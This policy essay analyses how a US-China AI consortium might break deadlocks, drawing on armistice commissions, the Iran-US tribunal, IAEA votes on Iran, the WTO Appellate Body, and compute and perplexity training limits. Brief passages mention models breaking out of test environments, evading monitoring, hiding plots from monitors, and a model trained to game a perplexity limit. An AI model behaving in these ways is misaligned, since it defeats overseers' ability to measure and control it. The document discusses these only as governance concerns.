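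At the North's official ports of entry, inspectors had to announce their visits two hours ahead and could not see original documents. What they saw always matched North Korea's figures exactly. From April 1954 the South imposed similar restrictions. *Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK V. I. Ivanov* (Ivanov, 1955) records that by December 1955 North Korea's foreign minister had heard from the Chinese ambassador that the Swiss wanted to add a member to make the number odd. This account was second-hand, and nothing came of the idea.

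On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. It called this a "remedial step" against a party that had broken its side of the contract, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. By mid-June all the teams had left their posts in both the North and the South. A year later the UN Command dropped the armistice's limit on new weapons. The commission survived, but Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023), in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, note that since 1956 it has helped to keep the armistice only by being there.

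A fifth member could have sent a team to Uiju sooner and broken the deadlock over the team's report, but it could not have made the base commander open the log. The UN Command also wanted to modernise its weapons, so it might have ended the inspections whatever the commission decided.

The other commission took custody of prisoners of war who had not chosen to go home. It had the same four members plus India, which provided the chairman and was explicitly the "umpire", and it decided by majority vote. The United Nations' *The Korean Question* (1954) describes how this worked. In September 1953 Czechoslovakia, supported by Poland, proposed breaking up the organisations that the prisoners had formed in the camps. Sweden and Switzerland disagreed and the proposal failed, so India can't have voted for it. In December India joined Poland and Czechoslovakia in adopting the commission's interim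 report by three votes to none, while Sweden and Switzerland abstained and wrote their own report.

India had a big advantage that arms inspectors lacked. Its own troops guarded the camps, which held almost 23,000 prisoners, so the commission could carry out many of its decisions without relying on either army. The job also lasted only a few months. A neutral member of an AI consortium would be in a similar position if it controlled something both powers needed, such as the keys needed to start new training runs. If it had only a vote, it would be more like a fifth member at Uiju.

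### Panels with third-country members

Iran and the United States went further in 1981 by giving outsiders a third of the seats on a tribunal. Iran had held 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen Iranian assets. As part of the settlement, the Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) created the tribunal to decide financial claims between the two countries and their nationals. Each government appoints three members, and those six choose three more from other countries. Most cases go to a panel of three, with one member appointed by each government and one from another country. The tribunal's decisions are final, and any country's courts can enforce its awards against either government.

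If the six can't agree on a third-country member, either government can ask an outside appointing authority to choose one. If that authority resigns, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague may designate another. This way, neither government can keep a seat empty by rejecting every candidate. But the appointing authority has great influence, so two rival powers would have to trust that person or institution in advance.

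The third-country member of a panel can't decide a case alone, because an award needs two of the three votes. In a case file published by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), an American member found so many errors in a decision that it would have been easier to dissent. But the Iranian member had already dissented, so a second dissent would have left the panel without a majority and therefore without a decision. The American reluctantly joined the panel's president. A panel like this can still deadlock if all three members want different outcomes and none gives way.

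The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal received about 1,000 claims of at least $250,000 and about 2,800 smaller ones, according to its website. *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* reports that by late 2018 the tribunal had issued more than 800 reasoned decisions and only a few disputes between the two governments remained. Its awards ranged from $100, for an unused plane ticket, to $68.2 million before interest. The American side won about 54% of the final and partial awards. By 1998 American claimants had received $2.14 billion, but only $495 million of this came from contested cases and the rest from settlements. As with the coin, the prospect of a decision probably encouraged many parties to settle.

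Iran repeatedly attacked the neutrality of the third-country members of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. In *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982), it claimed a right to disqualify a Swedish judge, Nils Mangård, on its own, but he stayed. On 3 September 1984, two of the Iranian judges assaulted him on the tribunal's steps, and the tribunal largely stopped working for several months, until Iran replaced them. Documents collected by Caplan in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports* show that, much later, Iran tried to remove the tribunal's president and another third-country judge through the appointing authority.

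Iran might have left the tribunal after so many quarrels, but $1 billion of its assets in the United States had gone into a fund to pay Americans who won their claims. In the 1990s Iran stopped topping up the fund, though it had promised to do so, and this led to more disputes before the tribunal. An AI consortium could also ask each power for a deposit, perhaps money or chips held in a third country. But a deposit that covers a commercial debt would look small to a government that thought a ruling threatened its security.

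### Could any tiebreak suit Washington and Beijing?

The United States and China have once before let another country decide a dispute between them. On 8 June 1953, an American general, for the UN Command, and a North Korean general, for his own army and China's, signed terms that made India the umpire over prisoners, a significant issue. The critic of AI 2040 suspects that neither power would willingly let another country decide, which is too strong if taken literally.

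But the armistice also supports the critic. The two sides accepted a tiebreaker for prisoners but an even split for weapons inspections, which affected how strong their armies would be. Forethought's overview of international organisations similarly finds that the strictest voting rules usually apply to money, security and changes to the rules. No great power in the three cases let a tiebreaker decide how strong it could become, and a tiebreaker on an AI capability ceiling would do that.

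One reply is that a government can accept a tiebreaker that doesn't favour it, as long as it's better than deadlock. Suppose a state rates the harm of losing a dispute at 4, of deadlock at 3, and of winning at 0. It should then accept any tiebreaker under which it expects to win more than a quarter of disputes. If it rates the harm of deadlock at only 1, it needs to win more than three quarters of them, and two states can't both win that often. A tiebreaker is therefore easier to agree on when the states fear deadlock, and harder when they distrust each other, since each may then expect to lose nine disputes out of ten.

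Rival powers should find it easier to agree on a tiebreak when they don't know whose companies the next dispute will hurt, as they would when choosing a default. But the historical evidence for this is thin. Iran and the United States created their tribunal for claims that mostly existed already, and Iran could foresee that it would usually be the defendant. Americans brought 579 of the 670 cases or groups of cases in the data analysis. Iran probably accepted because the tribunal was part of a bargain that unfroze its assets. That suggests a government may accept an unfavourable tiebreak if it gets something valuable in return.

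The powers could also use different tiebreaks for different decisions, and there is much better evidence for this. The Space Station's chair decides technical questions but not political ones. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed, divides some of its members into four groups on a council. Forethought reports that the council needs a simple majority for procedure, two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group for matters of substance, and unanimity for sharing out benefits. An AI consortium might let an outside authority fill a vacant post, use final offers for the budget, and have a neutral panel make the final decision on whether an inspection request was genuine. The two powers might keep their vetoes over the capability ceiling. That would leave the hardest dispute without a tiebreak, but it would stop a disagreement about the ceiling from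 blocking appointments and inspections too.

The most ambitious way to break a tie is to give middle powers the deciding vote. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls the more capable ones "bridge powers". Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think these countries could be "trusted brokers", by which they mean suppliers of reliable AI rather than judges of disputes between the two superpowers. The European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and they warn that a country relying on American or Chinese models could suffer if its supplier restricted the service. A middle power with a deciding vote would be an obvious target for this kind of pressure.

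A panel would be harder to capture than a single country. If each of five members had a 30% chance of giving in to Washington, independently of the others, the chance of a majority giving in would be about 16%. But their decisions wouldn't be independent if all five members used the same American chips. Middle powers that built their own advanced models, as Abecassis and colleagues recommend, would depend less on either superpower, but they would have their own interest in where the ceiling was set.

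The two powers could choose the panel by striking names from a list. Suppose nine candidate countries each prefer a different limit, from 1 to 9, and A and B take turns striking out four each. A removes the countries that want 6 to 9 and B removes those that want 1 to 4, which leaves the country that wants 5. Neither power has to trust the other's nominee, but both have to accept the list. If it had five American allies and four countries closer to China, China could strike out only four of the allies, so the United States could ensure that an ally was chosen.

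## Deciding by agreed tests and expert bodies

Two governments that can't agree on an arbiter might still agree on a measurement. Before any dispute arises, they could write a trigger rule into the treaty that specifies what action follows a given measured result. For example, the rule could require a training run to stop if it exceeds 10²⁴ operations.

In the notation *f*(*p*A, *p*B, *s*), the outcome under a trigger rule depends only on the measurement, *s*, and not on the two states' positions. If the limit is *L*, the outcome is "stop" when *s* reaches *L* and "continue" when it doesn't. The rule always gives a definite outcome, and neither leader has to give way. But the members can still fight over what to measure, where to put the limit, who does the measuring, who may contest the result, and who changes the limit later.

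A test can also appeal to both sides. Suppose A wants to permit a new training method and is 80% sure it would pass a safety test, while B wants to ban it and is 80% sure it would fail. If they agree to let the test decide, each sees an 80% chance of getting its way. Their estimates can't both be right, but each would prefer the test to a coin toss.

An agreed test can settle a dispute only if the two powers disagree about the facts. Suppose the test shows beyond doubt that a method has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If power A would accept a 2% risk and power B only 0.1%, the result won't settle their dispute unless they agreed beforehand how much risk was too much.

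### Three questions about ending a pause

In March 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, listed some questions for people who want the United States and China to pause AI together. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduces them. Three are about ending the pause. What specific standard would the two countries have to meet first? Who decides whether they have met it? And what happens if the two countries disagree about whether they have?

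Ball asked about ending a pause, but most of the proposed tests are for starting one. A crude warning sign, such as the size of a training run, can be enough to start a pause, but ending one requires showing that the danger has passed, which is much harder to measure.

### Counting operations

The most common trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the limits in several proposed treaties, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an estimate cited in MIRI's draft, that difference equals more than eight years of progress in algorithms.

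Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They chose low limits for MIRI's draft because they think setting the limits too high would do far more harm than setting them too low. Training that uses more than 10²² operations would need approval, and training that uses more than 10²⁴ would be banned. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new models of that size.

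The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored data centres. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴.

Experts disagree about whether a count of operations should include those used to improve a model after its initial training, or the extra ones developers can use on each answer it gives. Someone also has to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations. One proposed treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, while Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest a review every couple of months. If algorithms improve threefold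 a year, the limit would in effect loosen by about 20% between two-monthly reviews.

The MIRI draft answers Ball's questions much less precisely than it defines the ban. Its halt would last until superintelligence can be developed safely. Scher and colleagues offer it as a way to carry out a public statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Neither condition has a numerical threshold. If Washington thought both had been met and Beijing didn't, the halt would continue, because each would have a veto. The voting rule and the default of continuing the halt therefore settle Ball's third question, rather than any test.

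### Safety institutes with power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose using computation only as a first filter. Under their conditional treaty, a model above the computation limit would undergo audits of the model, the developer's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

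This test is closer to what governments care about, since a model's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. But "unacceptable" is a judgement, and the tests used to make it are still immature. Rewording a question can change a model's score a lot, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

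The results can also be hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering exam questions about viruses is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. He therefore recommends first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers, then designing tests to produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon.

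Such a trial would also need an agreed pass mark. Suppose 100 volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for the task, 50 with the model and 50 without it, and five in the first group succeed against two in the second. Even if the model made no difference, chance would put at least five of the seven successes in the first group about 22% of the time. Governments would disagree about whether the result was a warning or just noise, depending on how cautious they were. They would have less to argue about if they had agreed beforehand on the number of volunteers and the gap that counts as dangerous.

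The treaty would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments must show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who proposed the limit of 10²¹ operations, would make developers show that it is safe. When a test is as inconclusive as this one, the burden of proof also sets a default outcome, because the model goes ahead under the first rule and is stopped under the second.

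Ball's second question then applies to the network. Scholefield and colleagues list seven places that had safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China isn't among them, and Beijing is very unlikely to let those seven pause a Chinese project. If a Chinese institute joined and any institute could order a pause, every member would in effect have a veto over development. If the American and Chinese institutes both had to agree, the scientists voting would still work for the two governments, and each side could block a pause to protect its own companies.

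### Measuring perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit based on the model itself, regardless of how much computation went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested that developers use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. His proposal is for AI companies, but a consortium of states could adopt the same measure.

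A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *q*₁ to *q*N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*N)/*N*.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Better models score lower, so the rule would forbid training any model that scores below an agreed limit. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would stay above the limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

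*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the evaluation group METR, fits a trend to OpenAI's figures. On that trend, log-perplexity scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take a company eleven months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one. If a company could keep training during a three-month appeal against a result, it could cross that whole window before the appeal ended.

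Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out the policy behind the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to companies that didn't.

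Pachocki's milestone at least begins to answer Ball's first question, but the second and third remain open. Researchers could build and demonstrate a new monitoring method, though they would still have to agree on how many hidden plots it must catch, and in which models.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomed the idea but disputed the use of perplexity as the measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity measures only the first of two training stages. In that stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

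A perplexity limit would miss large differences in capability among OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but scored 127 and 149 on a broad measure of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137 for capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close together on OpenAI's graph, though almost three years of progress separate them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

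Kaplan's second objection is that companies could worsen the score with almost no effort and without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to the first Z in the test text, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. This is the worst possible score, so the limit would not block the model.

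An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but some cases would be less clear. A company might switch to a training method that predicts several tokens at once, perhaps for good reasons, and the old score would no longer mean the same thing. Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspect model to reveal abilities the company had hidden. American companies might accept such auditors from a neutral firm, but they would be less willing to let Chinese officials read the code.

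Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total score of 1,000 before dividing by *N*. If the first model splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second splits it into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and about 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first. Davidmanheim expects this to disadvantage Anthropic, since it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

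Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem, but the two powers would still have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code. A Chinese model might predict Chinese text better and English text worse than an American model of the same general ability, so the choice of language could decide whose model the rule stopped first. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. That seems right for American companies, but rival powers might take longer to agree on the third party than it would take to make the dataset.

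Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of producing a model with the wrong aims may be greater. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

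Using more measures would make the limit harder to evade but easier to dispute. If a model is over the limit on two measures and under it on two others, the treaty needs a rule for combining them. "Stop if any measure is over the limit" is clear and cautious, but one faulty measure could then halt everyone. An average would let a company offset a dangerous score with three harmless ones.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the perplexity limit, because even an imperfect one would slow development and companies could improve it later. They note that Pachocki named no adjudicator, and they support a version with a reasonable third party in that role.

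| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Operations used in training | Operations, then audits | Perplexity and other measures |
| Limit | 10²² for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Unacceptable risk | Still to be agreed |
| Who judges | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Network of safety institutes | Nobody named |
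| What allows further progress | Ability to develop superintelligence safely | Acceptable audit results | A milestone in monitoring AI |

### Why no list of tests is complete

Better drafting could fill some of these gaps, but economists have good reasons to think it could never fill them all. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published a theory of what happens when a contract doesn't cover every case. A publisher might pay a printer for 10,000 copies of a book and then want 2,000 more in a hurry. If the contract doesn't mention extra copies, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print them. Grossman and Hart called this a residual right of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out.

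Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every event or negotiate over every one they do foresee. Hart and John Moore studied another reason in 1988: both parties may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. An AI treaty would have all three problems. Its drafters might not foresee the next training method. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no features of a training run would take 1,024 rules, and an eleventh feature would double that number. American and Chinese engineers might both be sure that a company had deliberately worsened its perplexity score but be unable to prove it to an arbiter.

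The residual right affects what people do even before anyone uses it. Suppose A could spend 30 on a monitoring system that would make a new training method safe, and the method would then be worth 50 to A. The treaty doesn't mention the method. If A has the right to decide, it builds the system and gains 20. If B must also consent, B can wait until A has spent the money and then demand half the 50. A would get only 25, less than the 30 it spent, so it never builds the system.

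Hart and Moore concluded in 1990 that, under their assumptions, it is never best for two people each to have a veto over the same asset. But MIRI's draft gives the residual right to a council on which each power has a veto. Hart and Moore's model concerns investment in a business, where the worst result is usually a lost profit. If A alone could decide, it might approve a method that killed people in B's country too, so B might reasonably prefer to keep its veto even if some useful monitoring systems go unbuilt.

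Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that gaps in an agreement needn't matter so much. If the parties can predict how much they might gain or lose, they don't have to describe the events in advance. They can agree on a procedure in which each later reports what has happened, with penalties that make lying unprofitable. Relying on this between two nuclear powers would be risky, because it requires both to reason very carefully and not renegotiate afterwards, and it requires someone to collect the penalties.

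### How the Atomic Energy Agency decided on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency has combined technical findings with political votes for decades. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and its director general reports what they find, but only its 35-country Board of Governors can formally find a state in non-compliance. Such a finding requires a majority of those voting, and no country has a veto.

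In June 2003 the director general reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities as its safeguards agreement required. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed its first sanctions that December, three and a half years after the director general's report.

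Before its 2005 vote, the Board was waiting on negotiations rather than better measurements. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended some of its nuclear work in return for keeping the case away from the Security Council. The Board voted after Iran restarted part of that work in August 2005. A trigger rule would have been faster, but it would have prevented the Europeans from offering to keep the case away from the Council.

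A rule that treated any undeclared material as non-compliance would also have applied to South Korea. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern that November but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea's case did differ from Iran's, because its experiments were tiny and it cooperated with the inspectors. But it was also an American ally, and Iran's defenders could easily suspect that this had helped. The rule would have prevented that suspicion by treating the two countries alike.

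In 2025 the Board moved much faster. The director general sent it a comprehensive report on 31 May, and on 12 June it found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Russia and China voted against this time. The decision took 12 days, but inspectors had been asking about uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2019, and the Board had requested the report the previous November. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, so no one can tell what the finding alone would have achieved.

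If the Board had needed consensus, as MIRI's council would, Russia or China could have blocked the 2025 finding on Iran. An AI consortium would also often have weaker evidence than the Board had. Iran's case was easy to measure because uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can identify years later.

### Matching tests to decisions

Tests suit decisions about things that inspectors can count and neither side can easily disguise. Unexplained electricity use or a gap in the record of chip sales could trigger an inspection without a vote. The number of chips in an unregistered building could establish a violation, though the members would still have to choose a punishment. A training run that exceeded an agreed size, or a model that broke out of its test environment, could trigger a short pause, which would set the developer back a few weeks if the alarm turned out to be false.

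Some rules could also change by formula. The treaty could divide the limit on computation by three every year, so that 10²⁴ operations became about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and require a vote only to depart from that schedule. If algorithms actually improved tenfold a year, the limit would by then be about eleven times too high. The members would have to notice this and agree on a correction, but they would start from a roughly correct limit instead of the original one.

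New training methods need more judgement, because the treaty's tests will have been designed for older ones. Continual learning, for example, would undermine tests done before release. A panel of experts could say which tests no longer applied, and the treaty could keep the method illegal until the panel had devised new ones. Raising the capability ceiling also needs judgement. The members could require a model to pass certain tests before they considered a higher ceiling, but passing wouldn't prove that a more capable model was safe.

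Ending a long pause is the hardest decision to leave to a test, because it depends on how far people trust the available safety methods and how much risk they will accept for the benefits of better AI. The members could still agree in advance on a minimum, for instance that outside auditors must catch 95 of 100 faults planted in a model before anyone may propose a restart. That would give both governments a definite target. If the auditors caught 97 and Beijing still thought restarting was too dangerous, the consortium would have to vote.

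## Whether a decision rule binds states that can leave

Even a treaty that specifies an outcome for every dispute can't force a great power to accept those outcomes. The United States or China could ignore a vote, an arbiter or a test result, and nobody could arrest the government responsible. Sceptics conclude that strong states follow a rule only while it suits them, so power ultimately settles disputes. If they are right, a consortium's choice between vetoes, weighted votes and tiebreaks would hardly matter.

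States probably follow rules only while it suits them, as sceptics argue. But it can suit a state to obey a decision that goes against it if disobeying would mean losing the rest of the deal.

### When obeying is worth the loss

Suppose a decision goes against State A, and obeying it would cost A a loss of *L* now. If A obeys, the deal continues and brings it a benefit of *b* in every later period. If A refuses, the other members end the deal. A puts a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, on the next period, so a benefit of 10 next year is worth 10δ today, and the same benefit a year later is worth 10δ². The future benefits of staying add up to

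*b*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = *b* × δ/(1 − δ).

A obeys as long as *L* is no greater than this.

Suppose the loss is 30 and the benefit is 10 a year. If δ is 0.8, staying is worth 40, so A accepts the decision. If δ is 0.7, staying is worth only about 23, so A leaves. The threshold is 0.75. Other governments can't observe δ directly, and an election could move it across that threshold.

Eric Posner and Alan Sykes predict that states that care more about the future will accept weaker voting rules, such as a simple majority, according to Forethought's overview of international organisations. This fits the condition, because a patient state can tolerate losing some votes for later benefits. The overview also links unanimity with high compliance and weighted voting with lower compliance. But a member with a veto never has to carry out a decision it voted against, so high compliance under unanimity doesn't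 show that the rule constrains anyone.

### If one side expects to win the race

The formula assumes that the deal could go on forever. A decisive lead in AI would end the deal, because the leader would no longer need the other members' cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.8, but each year there is a 10% chance that someone gains such a lead and the benefits stop. The weight on the next year falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and staying is worth about 26. A would now refuse the decision it would otherwise have accepted, and it would do so at any yearly chance above about 6%.

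A state that expects to win the race also has more to lose by obeying, since the consortium may ban the research that would put it ahead. One of AI 2040's authors, replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, wrote that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. That seems right, but the commitment problem remains, because the weaker side may expect the leader to abandon the deal later, which makes its own future benefits less certain.

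The lead could develop even under the deal. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander considers what would happen if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two started equal, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would therefore have all parties monitor growth as well as AI training.

All this assumes that the race can still be won. If a shared ceiling and good inspections convinced both powers that neither could get far ahead, they would have a longer future to protect. MACD is meant to help by making it pointless to leave and race. But a government would have to believe that leaving was pointless even when a decision had just gone against it.

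### How the WTO made its rulings automatic

The dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which the critic of AI 2040 cites, is the best test of whether powerful states obey a procedure. It replaced a much weaker system under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governments signed in 1947 as a temporary arrangement.

Under GATT, a ruling needed consensus, so the losing state could block it. The United States disliked this and began imposing its own sanctions on countries it judged to be breaking the rules. Europe and Japan objected. As Brewster and Chilton explain in *Supplying Compliance*, the WTO's system was a compromise. The United States got compulsory procedures, strict deadlines and the possibility of authorised retaliation. In return, members gave up the right to retaliate before the WTO had ruled.

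Since 1995, a panel has heard each World Trade Organization dispute, and its ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it, a rule called reverse consensus. The winner would have to agree to the rejection, so adoption of rulings is practically automatic. Either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, three of whom heard each appeal.

A member that loses a ruling can keep the policy that broke the rules and accept retaliation from the states it has harmed. This limits how much it can lose from the ruling. If A would lose 30 by obeying but only 20 from retaliation, it would stay in the deal even with a δ of 0.7, because staying is worth about 23. The drawback is that the forbidden policy continues. That may be tolerable when the policy is a tariff, but a consortium could hardly let a member pay a fine and carry on training a dangerous model.

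### How often members obeyed

*Legalization and Compliance* (Kucik, Peritz and Puig, 2022) examines Appellate Body decisions from 1995 to 2015 and how governments responded. Accused states lost more than 90% of the time and complied by the deadline in just under half of cases. The United States complied on time in 48% of cases. Its loss rate was 89%, compared with 92% for all members, according to Kucik's *The Crisis in Geneva*.

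If power alone decided disputes, the United States, as the strongest member, would have won more often or obeyed rulings less often than the others. These figures show little sign of either. But they cover only disputes that reached a ruling, and weaker countries may have been afraid to bring some cases against the United States. They also don't show how many governments would have changed their policies without a ruling.

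Compliance also depended on whether the president or Congress had to act. After the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the president withdrew them by executive order. Congress took until 2004 to repeal a tax subsidy for exporters that the WTO had ruled illegal in 2000. Brewster and Chilton found that needing Congress to act reduced and delayed American compliance more than any other factor. Even an American president who sincerely promised to obey an AI consortium might therefore have to wait for Congress, as happened with the IMF's quota increase.

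Governments were also less likely to comply when judges stretched the rules. WTO rulings formally bind only the parties to a dispute, but the Appellate Body relied heavily on its earlier decisions and sometimes extended them to new areas. In one case, Mexico challenged how the United States calculated whether foreign companies were selling steel at unfairly low prices, and the judges ruled against a method that Washington thought the treaty allowed. The United States missed its 2009 deadline and reached only a partial settlement, in 2013. Kucik and colleagues found that the United States complied with 38% of rulings on such pricing disputes when the judges hadn't extended a precedent, but only 18% when they had. The extended rulings may have been harder to obey for other reasons, but the pattern held across WTO members when the researchers controlled for the economic stakes.

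An AI consortium's technical panel could cause the same resentment. If the treaty banned "unsafe" training and the panel gradually applied that word to more methods, a government might feel it was obeying rules it had never accepted.

### The decision that still needed consensus

The WTO's members made rulings automatic but kept ordinary consensus for appointing judges. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017. As judges' terms ended, the Appellate Body shrank, falling below the three judges needed to hear an appeal on 11 December 2019 and having none by the end of 2020. The Biden administration continued the block. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists complaints that include missed deadlines, judges who kept hearing cases after their terms ended, and reviews of facts that panels had already settled.

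A state that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending. At the end of 2022, 25 disputes were stuck this way, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*. In February 2026 the United States made such an appeal after losing a case that China brought over American clean-energy tax credits. On the same day it blocked new judges for the 95th time, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

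By 24 November, members had proposed filling the vacancies 102 times. Colombia made the 102nd proposal on behalf of 132 members, and the United States refused again. It said it had identified 56 examples of the judges creating new rights or obligations between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). On most matters, the WTO's founding agreement lets members decide by majority vote when they can't reach consensus, but it makes an exception for the body that appoints the judges.

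Attempts to reform the system have failed so far. In 2022 trade ministers set a 2024 deadline for repairing it. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat who led the talks, produced a draft text in February 2024 but reportedly lost his post a week later, and the members missed the deadline. A day of discussion about wider WTO reform at their March 2026 conference in Yaoundé also achieved nothing meaningful, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). Members broadly agree that they should keep deciding by consensus, so any of them can block a change to the system.

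Some World Trade Organization members have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators replace the Appellate Body in hearing appeals in disputes between them. China and the European Union both belong, but the United States does not. A similar arrangement that lacked one of the two leading powers would be of little use to an AI consortium, because it couldn't stop that power from racing ahead.

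The WTO's history is a strong argument for the sceptics. The most powerful member disabled the procedure without leaving, and it kept the benefits of membership that the formula assumes it would lose. The other members could have tried to shut it out, but that would have damaged their own trade. Howse (2026) examines proposals to expel the United States and the consequences if it withdrew voluntarily. A threat to end an AI deal would be similarly weak if the other members depended on the strongest one for chips or models.

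But the WTO's procedure worked for more than two decades, and it failed where its designers had left every member a veto over appointing judges. A default rule, such as letting judges stay until their successors took office, could have prevented this. The snapback of sanctions on Iran had the same weakness, since monitoring the sanctions still needed fresh votes. However, a better appointments rule might not have saved the WTO's system, because a United States determined to resist the judges could have ignored their rulings or left.

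### Power behind equal votes

Powerful states can also use the possibility of leaving to get the decisions they want. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, studied how GATT and the WTO reached consensus. Every member formally had an equal say, but the United States and Europe dominated the agenda. Governments launched rounds of trade talks by bargaining within the rules, which tended to produce balanced results that left everyone better off. But they closed the rounds, and created the binding law, by bargaining based on power. The results were lopsided, and some members may have ended up worse off.

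The WTO itself began this way. At the end of the talks that created it, the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new organisation. Other countries were free to refuse, but to keep their guaranteed access to those two large markets they had to accept the whole package, including obligations that many of them disliked.

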